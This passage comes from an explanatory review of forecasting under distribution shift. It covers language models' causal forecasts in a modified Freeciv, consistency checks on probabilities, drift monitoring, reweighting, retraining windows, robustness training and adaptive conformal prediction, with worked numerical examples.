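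A forecaster can always score 0 by predicting no effect, so luck in the game doesn't explain the negative scores, although it does limit the best possible score for size to 0.39. The models seem to have overreacted to the mere mention of a change. Claude Opus 5's predicted effects were 88% as large for placebos as for real changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were slightly larger for placebos. The earlier placebo result for Claude Opus 4.5 is consistent with this, because forecasts can move up and down without changing the average Brier score much.

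Freeciv is also much simpler than the real world. Its computer-run civilizations follow fixed rules, while people may change their behaviour when they learn of a policy, as in the example of inflation and unemployment. Astral Codex Ten argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in reality, which would make the game useful for preliminary results. Li and colleagues report that overall scores on their benchmark correlate with real forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95. But each comparison has only four to six models, and a model that makes good ordinary forecasts on those leaderboards may still make poor causal ones.

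### Checking answers against each other

Researchers can find some forecasting mistakes without knowing the outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) checked a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a search engine. They took questions from ForecastBench, generated related ones and asked each separately. For events and their opposites, the squared error was 0.047, or a typical discrepancy of about 22 percentage points. Some of this discrepancy may have come from searches that returned different news for the two questions.

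The researchers then trained a smaller model to read each group of related forecasts, together with the reasoning behind them, and revise the probabilities. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Adjusting the probabilities mathematically to remove every inconsistency improved it by only 2.8%.

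*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the neighbouring range and 81.67% for the two combined. Someone who bets on each range separately and against the combination makes 1.1 cents per dollar wagered, whatever the stock does. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

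Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities much less consistent.

Questions about combinations of events were a particular problem. When the researchers added questions about two stocks together, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.24 cents per dollar, more than its entire average on the simpler questions. Such errors may look negligible, but they matter for conditional forecasts because

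P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to a coup and a 3% probability to a coup followed by a bank run. The probability of a bank run given a coup is then 60%. If the model had assigned 4% instead of 3%, that probability would be 80%. Small errors in the probability of the combination have the largest effect when the condition is rare.

A causal mistake can pass all these checks. Someone who wrongly believes that opposition victories cause downturns can still give 53% for a bad economy after a victory, 29% after a defeat and 40% overall. Since the opposition wins 45% of the elections, these numbers are consistent.

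### Far from the record

Consistency checks are attractive for predictions about distant events because they don't require waiting for the outcome. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They report that the model's long-term predictions became much more consistent, but this doesn't establish that the predictions became more accurate.

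Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares forecasts of how likely the rate of colds is to be halved by 2040, which nobody can check yet. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. Their agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because all three may rest on the same assumptions.

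FutureSearch made one such assumption in its explanation. It called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", but the question didn't exclude such acceleration. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI greatly speeds up medicine before 2040, and that the chance of halving colds is 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is 12.5%, but a forecaster who considers only ordinary progress will say 5%. Long-range forecasts therefore depend on conditional forecasts even when the question doesn't state a condition.

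The same explanation listed several requirements, such as finding a treatment and getting people to use it. If there are four requirements and each has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives a 6% chance of meeting them all. But a treatment that works extremely well would also be easier to fund and more popular. If the first requirement has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is 26%. A forecaster who forgets to make each step conditional on the previous ones can make an ambitious project look almost impossible.

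Asking the AI to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to solve the problem. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises all its AI-related estimates, even those that should fall. For example, if AI progress is very fast, a model released this year is less likely to still be in wide use in 2030. Researchers could test for this mistake by including questions whose answers should move in opposite directions. The experts' account is informal, but the mistake resembles the overreaction in Freeciv, where models predicted effects even for placebos.

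Researchers could test long-range forecasts without waiting decades by asking a model with no information from after a certain date to predict what came next. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggested that instructing a current model to ignore later events isn't enough, so developers have to leave later text out of the training data. Talkie, trained on text from before 1931, is an early example. Other models' cutoffs can be unclear. Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen3 models for their cutoff and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024, so they tested their model only on events after April 2025, when Qwen3 was released.

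A model trained only on old text also has less to learn from, so its bad forecasts may reflect a weak model rather than the difficulty of looking decades ahead. The answers to historical questions are closely related to each other. Nearly all of a thousand questions about the world in 1950 would depend on the Second World War, so a model that failed to predict the war could get hundreds wrong for that one reason. And since we have only one history, the test can't show whether the model would be right about a world without the war.

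### Known causes or familiar stories

A model that has learned how several causes work may be able to predict their combined effect in a situation nobody has described. This is the best reason to expect language models to answer what-if questions well, and Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that any agent that adapts well to enough interventions must have learned a causal model. But language models may instead repeat what usually follows a coup or a tax cut in their training texts. Both methods would often produce the same answer, because many common stories are true, so ordinary forecasting questions can't show which one a model is using.

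The difference between forecasting quantities and predicting the effects of a change is clearer in Freeciv. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did with a manual and tools, but its score for the direction of effects was 0.16, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.58. Forecasting what usually happens evidently doesn't require knowing what a change would do. The placebo results also suggest that the models weren't tracing the effects of each change, since a forecaster who did so would have predicted little or no effect from an irrelevant one.

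But the models may have lacked knowledge of the game rather than the ability to use it. Li and colleagues had modified Freeciv, so even a model that had read about the game couldn't know all of its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's manual described the rules and regularities from 447 other games. With the manual and tools, its score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13 and its selectivity from −0.02 to 0.86. This is the best evidence that a language model can apply causal knowledge to new cases once it has it, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the manual from that of the tools. Study notes raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score for size by 0.24, which would still leave it well below zero.

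GPT-5.6 Sol also forecast effects better when it first predicted intermediate states of the game, and better still when it wrote a program to simulate the game, which the researchers ran 50 times. This test covered only 30 points in the games, and weaker models gained less from predicting intermediate states. Models could also make mistakes in the steps and still do well on the final answer. Between 4.7% and 9.5% of their predictions beat a simple trend forecast on the final answer but not on the steps leading to it.

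There is less evidence about real events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that models forecast worse when prompted to write a narrative, even when given the same news articles. Storytelling can therefore reduce accuracy, but this doesn't show that models rely on stories when asked only for a probability. SocietyBench, which Li and colleagues mention as related work, removes names and shifts dates in records of social events. This makes it harder for a model to recognise an event and remember what followed, but the model could still predict the outcome from the way such events usually end.

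A better test would use cases in which the usual pattern and the causal mechanism lead to opposite predictions. For example, high interest rates often accompany high inflation because central banks raise rates to fight it. A forecaster who relies on this pattern will expect more inflation after an unexpected rate rise, while one who understands why central banks raise rates will expect less.

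## How can shift be detected, and which remedies work?

Engineers can monitor a predictor, correct it, train it differently from the start, or limit how much depends on it. Each remedy relies on something staying the same and fails when that changes.

### Monitoring inputs

The easiest way to monitor for shift is to compare recent inputs with those in the training data. A two-sample test calculates how often differences at least as large as those observed would occur if both samples came from the same distribution. When each input contains thousands of values, as an image does, engineers usually compress it to a few numbers first. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) got the best results by compressing inputs with a pretrained classifier and then running two-sample tests.

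These tests can raise false alarms over harmless covariate shift. Suppose 5% of the purchases in a bank's training data were foreign, and one day 5.1% of a million purchases are foreign. The difference is more than four standard errors, so the test raises an alarm. But if each foreign purchase is as risky as before, the detector may need no repair.

The tests can also miss concept shift. Suppose thieves learn to copy honest customers, and fraud rises from 2% to 10% of foreign purchases while the mix of purchases stays the same. No test on inputs can detect this, because the inputs haven't changed.

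*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to separate harmful shifts from benign ones by training a second model to estimate the first model's errors. This can prevent a false alarm when the only change is that easy cases become more common. But the second model learned from old errors, so its estimates are reliable only if the relationship between inputs and errors stays the same. In fraud detection, for example, if thieves start making purchases that look like honest ones, the estimated error stays as low as before.

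### Monitoring errors

Once outcomes arrive, engineers can measure errors directly. Suppose a bank's detector normally misjudges 5% of cases, and the bank raises an alarm when the measured error rate is three standard errors above that. If the true rate jumps to 15%, the bank needs about 43 outcomes to detect the change, but if it rises only to 7%, the bank needs about 1,070. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly reports that its method's expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

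Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 99.4%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore uses sequential tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. They also work when outcomes arrive late or in batches.

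How quickly a monitor reacts also depends on the period it averages over. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the average risk since monitoring began. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 days and 15% after that, this average reaches 7% only 250 days after the change. A monitor that covers only recent weeks would react sooner, but its estimates would be noisier.

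A test on errors can't detect a shift until the outcomes exist, which took 180 days for the cancer clinics. A bank can shorten its wait by checking a random sample of purchases, including ones the detector didn't flag. With 50 checks a day, it could detect the jump to 15% within a day but would need about three weeks to detect the rise to 7%.

### Importance weighting

If only the inputs have changed in frequency, engineers can reweight the old examples to match the new mix. Each example gets the weight

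w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the distribution of inputs in training and q(x) the one in use. The average weighted loss on the old examples then estimates the loss in use:

∫ L(y, f(x)) q(x) p(y | x) dx dy = ∫ w(x) L(y, f(x)) p(x) p(y | x) dx dy

Suppose 10% of the training purchases were foreign, and half of purchases now are. The detector is wrong about 2% of domestic purchases and 10% of foreign ones, so its average error on the old examples is 2.8%. Weighting the domestic examples by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the foreign ones by 0.5/0.1 = 5 raises that average to 6%, which is the correct error rate on current purchases.

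Weighting increases the variance of the estimate because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. A common approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of examples by the average squared weight. The table applies this formula to 10,000 training examples when half of purchases after deployment are foreign.

| Foreign share in training | Weight of a foreign example | Effective number of examples |
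|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 50 | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 500 | about 40 |
| None | undefined | none for foreign purchases |

In the last row, the new inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, so weighting the training examples cannot make up for the missing ones. Small changes in many inputs can be nearly as bad. If 20 independent inputs are normally distributed and each mean moves by half a standard deviation, 10,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 67 unweighted examples from the new distribution.

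Reweighting also assumes that p(y | x) is unchanged and that the weights are right. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that a version of reweighting for prediction ranges requires knowing the ratio of new to old input densities or estimating it very accurately. Engineers usually estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When the classifier separates them almost perfectly, the weights become extreme, so the method is least reliable when the shift is largest.

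### Correcting for label shift

The bank in the first example could rescale its probabilities once it knew the new fraud rate. Under pure label shift, it can work out this rate without any new outcomes. If the detector flags a share s of purchases, the fraud rate is

π = (s − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The detector caught 90% of frauds and flagged 1% of honest purchases. If it now flags 1.178% of purchases, the estimated fraud rate is (0.01178 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.2%, which matches the true rate.

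But the formula assumes that honest and fraudulent purchases each look as they did before. When honest customers began to behave oddly, the extra false alarms would have inflated its estimate of fraud. The correction is also very noisy for a weak detector, because it divides by the small difference between the two rates.

### Retraining and the choice of window

Retraining on recent data can handle concept shift if the new outcomes are available and the new relation between inputs and outcomes lasts. The main choice is how far back the training data should go.

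Suppose a shop estimates next week's average demand from its average sales over the last w weeks. Weekly sales have random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and true demand drifts by δ a week. The expected squared error of the estimate is

100/w + δ² × ((w + 1)/2)²

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window includes more weeks, and the second is staleness, which grows because the average week in the window is then older. The table gives the square root of this error, and how far off the estimate is, on average, four weeks after a sudden jump of 50 with no other drift.

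| Window | Slow drift (0.1 a week) | Fast drift (1 a week) | Four weeks after a jump of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7.1 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 4.1 | 5.4 | 17 |
| 27 weeks | 2.4 | 14.1 | 43 |
| 52 weeks | 3.0 | 26.5 | 46 |

The best window is 27 weeks for the slow drift and six for the fast one, and neither works well after the jump. Some systems therefore shorten the window automatically when its older and newer parts differ significantly. This avoids a fixed window length, but the system still needs enough new data to detect the difference.

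A short training window can also discard data that will become relevant again, for example when shops reopen after a lockdown. Keeping the old version of the predictor and testing it on new outcomes is an easy precaution.

### Training for robustness

Other methods try to make a predictor robust before anything changes. They use training data from several environments, such as different hospitals.

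Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss in the worst environment instead of the average loss. Suppose one model is wrong in 2% of cases at a large hospital and 30% at a small one, while another is wrong in 5% and 10%. If the large hospital supplies 95% of cases, ordinary training selects the first model, because its average error is 3.4% compared with 5.25%. DRO selects the second. If the hospitals later supply equal numbers of cases, the second model's error is 7.5% and the first's is 16%. DRO protects against changes in the mix of known hospitals, but not against a hospital unlike any of them.

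Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features for which the same decision rule works best in every training environment. A metal token on an X-ray may indicate pneumonia in one hospital and not in another, so a model trained with IRM should rely on signs in the lungs instead. But if the token indicates pneumonia equally well in all the training hospitals, there is no basis in the data for rejecting it.

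Neither method clearly beat ordinary training in fair comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built DomainBed, a test with seven collections of datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art across all of them. They also argued that a robustness method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Researchers who choose the settings by checking results in the new environment are using outcomes that an engineer wouldn't have. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, used realistic shifts, such as images from new hospitals and wildlife cameras. Models trained the ordinary way lost substantial accuracy under these shifts, and the special methods mostly failed to recover it.

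*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports an extreme case in which the colour of handwritten digits predicts their class in the training environments but predicts the opposite class in the test. Ordinary training got 21.1% right, invariant risk minimization 21.5%, and a form of distributionally robust optimization 21.2%. The paper's own method got 59.9%, so the task wasn't impossible, but that result needs independent confirmation because it comes from the method's inventors.

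One explanation is that robustness penalties conflict with accuracy. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the penalty and the training error together can raise the training error so much that the predictor does worse everywhere. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) attribute the differences between methods largely to how complex a predictor each allows. They recommend ordinary training with a limit on complexity, chosen by leaving out one environment at a time and testing on it. This is a sensible default because it tests the predictor on an environment it wasn't trained on, though that environment may be more like the training environments than the next real one will be.

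### Does broader pretraining help more?

Developers now usually start from a network pretrained on a huge dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image classifiers on shifted images, and 14 of the top 15 had been pretrained on both images and text. The best of these had an accuracy of 0.87, versus 0.79 for the best model pretrained on a large set of images without human labels or text.

Much of this success may come from training on the kinds of images that were supposed to be new. CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, does well on drawings and paintings, which researchers had used to test classifiers trained on photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that a typical web collection of 200 million images contains at least 16 million drawings and paintings. ImageNet, the older standard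 training set, has about 5,000 or more. When they trained CLIP on 57 million images filtered to contain only photographs and similar pictures, it did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings.

The broader data is still useful to someone who needs to classify drawings. It widens the range of cases covered in training, as storms elsewhere did for the weather models that learned about Dubai's rain. But the network's success after training on that data is weaker evidence that it could handle a style that wasn't on the web.

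Special methods for handling shift seem to add little on images that pretraining did not prepare the network for. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted test images by how well a pretrained network already matched them with the right label. After further training, accuracy was close to perfect for the best-matched images and could be almost zero for the worst-matched. Every method they evaluated struggled on the poorly matched images, and recent methods did no better on them than older ones. Some of those images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make any method look bad.

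Further training can make a model worse. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that on extremely unfamiliar images, every method that retrained all of CLIP did worse than the unchanged model. An older robustness method, which removes features that reveal which environment an image came from, did worse than ordinary further training.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found exceptions in which some special methods, applied to pretrained networks, beat much larger models on certain shifts. Most of these methods trained on altered copies of the images. Their advantage disappeared on the hardest kind of shift in the study, where a misleading feature, such as the colour of the digits, predicted the answer in training. On the evidence up to 2025, broad pretraining is a better first choice than a robustness penalty, but neither reliably stops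 a model from using a shortcut that works on the training data.

### Why confidence is unreliable under shift

If a predictor's confidence fell on unfamiliar cases, users could at least tell when to distrust it. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found that confidence became less reliable as the shift increased, even after they had recalibrated the models on held-out data without the shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped most, but the averages also became less reliable as the shift increased.

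The network's mathematical form partly explains this. Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network's score follows a straight line, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. If the score is 2x, the probability is 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5, so a network whose training examples all lie below x = 1 is most confident where it has no examples.

Conformal prediction builds a forecast range from the model's past errors instead of its own confidence. For a 90% range, it finds the error size that 90% of recent errors stayed below, then extends the range by that amount on either side of the forecast. If old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the range contains the outcome about 90% of the time, however poor the model. A break violates this assumption because the old errors are smaller than the new ones,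 which makes the range too narrow.

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès, adjusts the range after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the miss rate the method currently uses to set the range, and γ is the step size. The term err(t) is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, three steps might go as follows:

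- A miss changes α(t) from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955, so the next range is a 90.45% range.
- Another miss lowers it to 0.0910, which widens the range further.
- A hit raises it to 0.0910 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0915, which narrows the range slightly.

The adjustments after nine hits cancel the adjustment after one miss, so the method settles only when it misses 10% of the time. This requires no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès prove that, with these settings, the miss rate after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 181/T, which is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts. The guarantee is uninformative for the first 200 forecasts because it allows a miss rate of 100%.

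### The first days after a break

Gibbs and Candès used the last 1,250 trading days of errors in their stock-market test. If errors suddenly became larger than any in that window, the method with the step size above would miss 19 times in a row before its range reached even the smallest of the new errors. Without the adaptive step, it would miss 126 times. Even with the adaptive step, a trader could lose everything in those 19 days. The method later makes up for the misses with ranges that are too wide, which restores its average miss rate but doesn't recover the trader's losses.

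In their test, a fixed method's ranges failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near its target. But they measured coverage over 500 days at a time, so 19 extra misses in the worst weeks would lower it by less than four percentage points. The result therefore doesn't show that the adaptive method's ranges were reliable in those weeks.

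El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, simulated sudden breaks. With a window of 250 past errors, coverage averaged over the previous 100 steps took 102 to 131 steps to return to 89% after the average error jumped by four standard deviations. The actual recovery was probably faster, because a burst of misses stays in a 100-step average for 100 steps. Longer delays before outcomes arrived generally made the initial failure deeper, but not always longer.

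A shorter window of 100 errors sped up recovery in 24 of 28 comparisons when the average error jumped. When the errors became more scattered, recovery was faster with the longer window in 27 of 35 comparisons. The researchers had chosen a smaller step size for the shorter window in those cases, which probably slowed its recovery, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of window length.

A larger step size makes the ranges adapt faster but also makes them unstable in calm periods. Even perfect 90% ranges would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 forecasts, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must stay much closer to 1,000 has to make some ranges too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that these errors in width are unavoidable when the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the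 number of forecasts. The standard adaptive method keeps the deviation within a constant divided by T, a tighter limit, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even if nothing changes.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2025) presents another way to speed up recovery. Each time an outcome arrives, the method recalculates past errors as if the updated model had made the old forecasts. Jun and Ohn report ranges up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target. The recalculation is fast only for models whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes, which excludes most large neural networks.

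A range that regains its coverage may be too wide to use. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that after a break, adaptive methods restored coverage mainly by widening all their ranges. A hospital can't plan staffing from a forecast of 0 to 50,000 patients, even if the true number falls within it.

### Abstention, fallbacks and human judgment

A system can also refer a case to a person instead of deciding it. If a wrong decision costs $100 and a human check costs $10, the system should refer every case with more than a 10% chance of error. But that calculation needs a reliable probability, and shift makes the probability unreliable. Also referring cases whose inputs are far from the training data is safer, though this still misses concept shift in familiar inputs.

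Referring unusual cases to people works only while there are few of them. When honest customers changed their behaviour, the number of cases the bank flagged tripled. A team with time to check only the usual number would have left two-thirds of them unchecked, when most of the flags were wrong.

Another option is to fall back to a simpler model. Repeating the latest figure was more accurate than Google Flu Trends and most models of COVID-19 cases, so a health agency could switch to this method whenever its errors over the past few weeks have been smaller than the main model's. The agency would switch only after some bad forecasts, and the simple model is also wrong during rapid growth, but its mistakes are easy to understand.

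People can sometimes react sooner because they know the cause of a change. Staff at American Express could guess why customers were buying so much in March 2020 without waiting months for labelled purchases, but nobody has published error rates showing how well their manual overrides worked. The best evidence that manual adjustment can help comes from a hand-adjusted model of COVID-19 cases that beat the main ensemble, though it was never tested on Delta or Omicron.

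There is no good evidence that people generally forecast surprises better than models do, and the Metaculus comparison doesn't score surprises separately. Human overrides can also add errors if people intervene whenever a forecast looks odd. An organisation can check whether overrides help by recording both the model's forecast and the human's, then scoring them on the same cases.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a case in which a simple rule might have helped. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American shares lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later. Trading algorithms were one suspected cause, and they apparently did not check whether other reliable news sources had reported the explosions. Waiting for a second source would have prevented such trades, but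 it would also slow reactions to real attacks.

Scenario planning prepares for several possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether a new disease will bring 20 patients a week or 400. It can arrange to open wards in a nearby hotel at short notice, which is affordable if 20 come and adequate if 400 do. The plan fails only in a scenario nobody considered, such as a disease that mostly affects nurses.

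### Which remedy for which change

Automatic methods such as error monitoring, regular retraining and adaptive ranges can keep up with gradual drift, because new outcomes arrive before the old model is badly wrong. CSET considers machine learning best suited to settings with continuous new data and no single high-stakes decision, such as translation and web search. Adversaries are an exception even when each change is small, because they choose the changes that the current model handles worst.

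After a sudden break, the same methods start too late. If the cause is known, a person can choose the right correction before enough new data arrive to identify it, such as a new base rate for label shift or a shorter window for a changed relation. Otherwise, the safest response is to limit how much depends on the forecast until enough outcomes have arrived, as Zillow could have done by buying fewer homes.

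Reweighting and retraining can't prepare a model for a wholly new event, because there are no examples to weight or learn from. Broader training data help if something similar has happened elsewhere, and simulated extremes help if the simulator's physics is right. Without similar events or a reliable simulator, planners need a plan whose results are tolerable even if the forecast is wrong. A city that has never had a cyclone can't learn its cyclone risk from its own records, but it can put the hospital's generators on the roof instead of in the basement.
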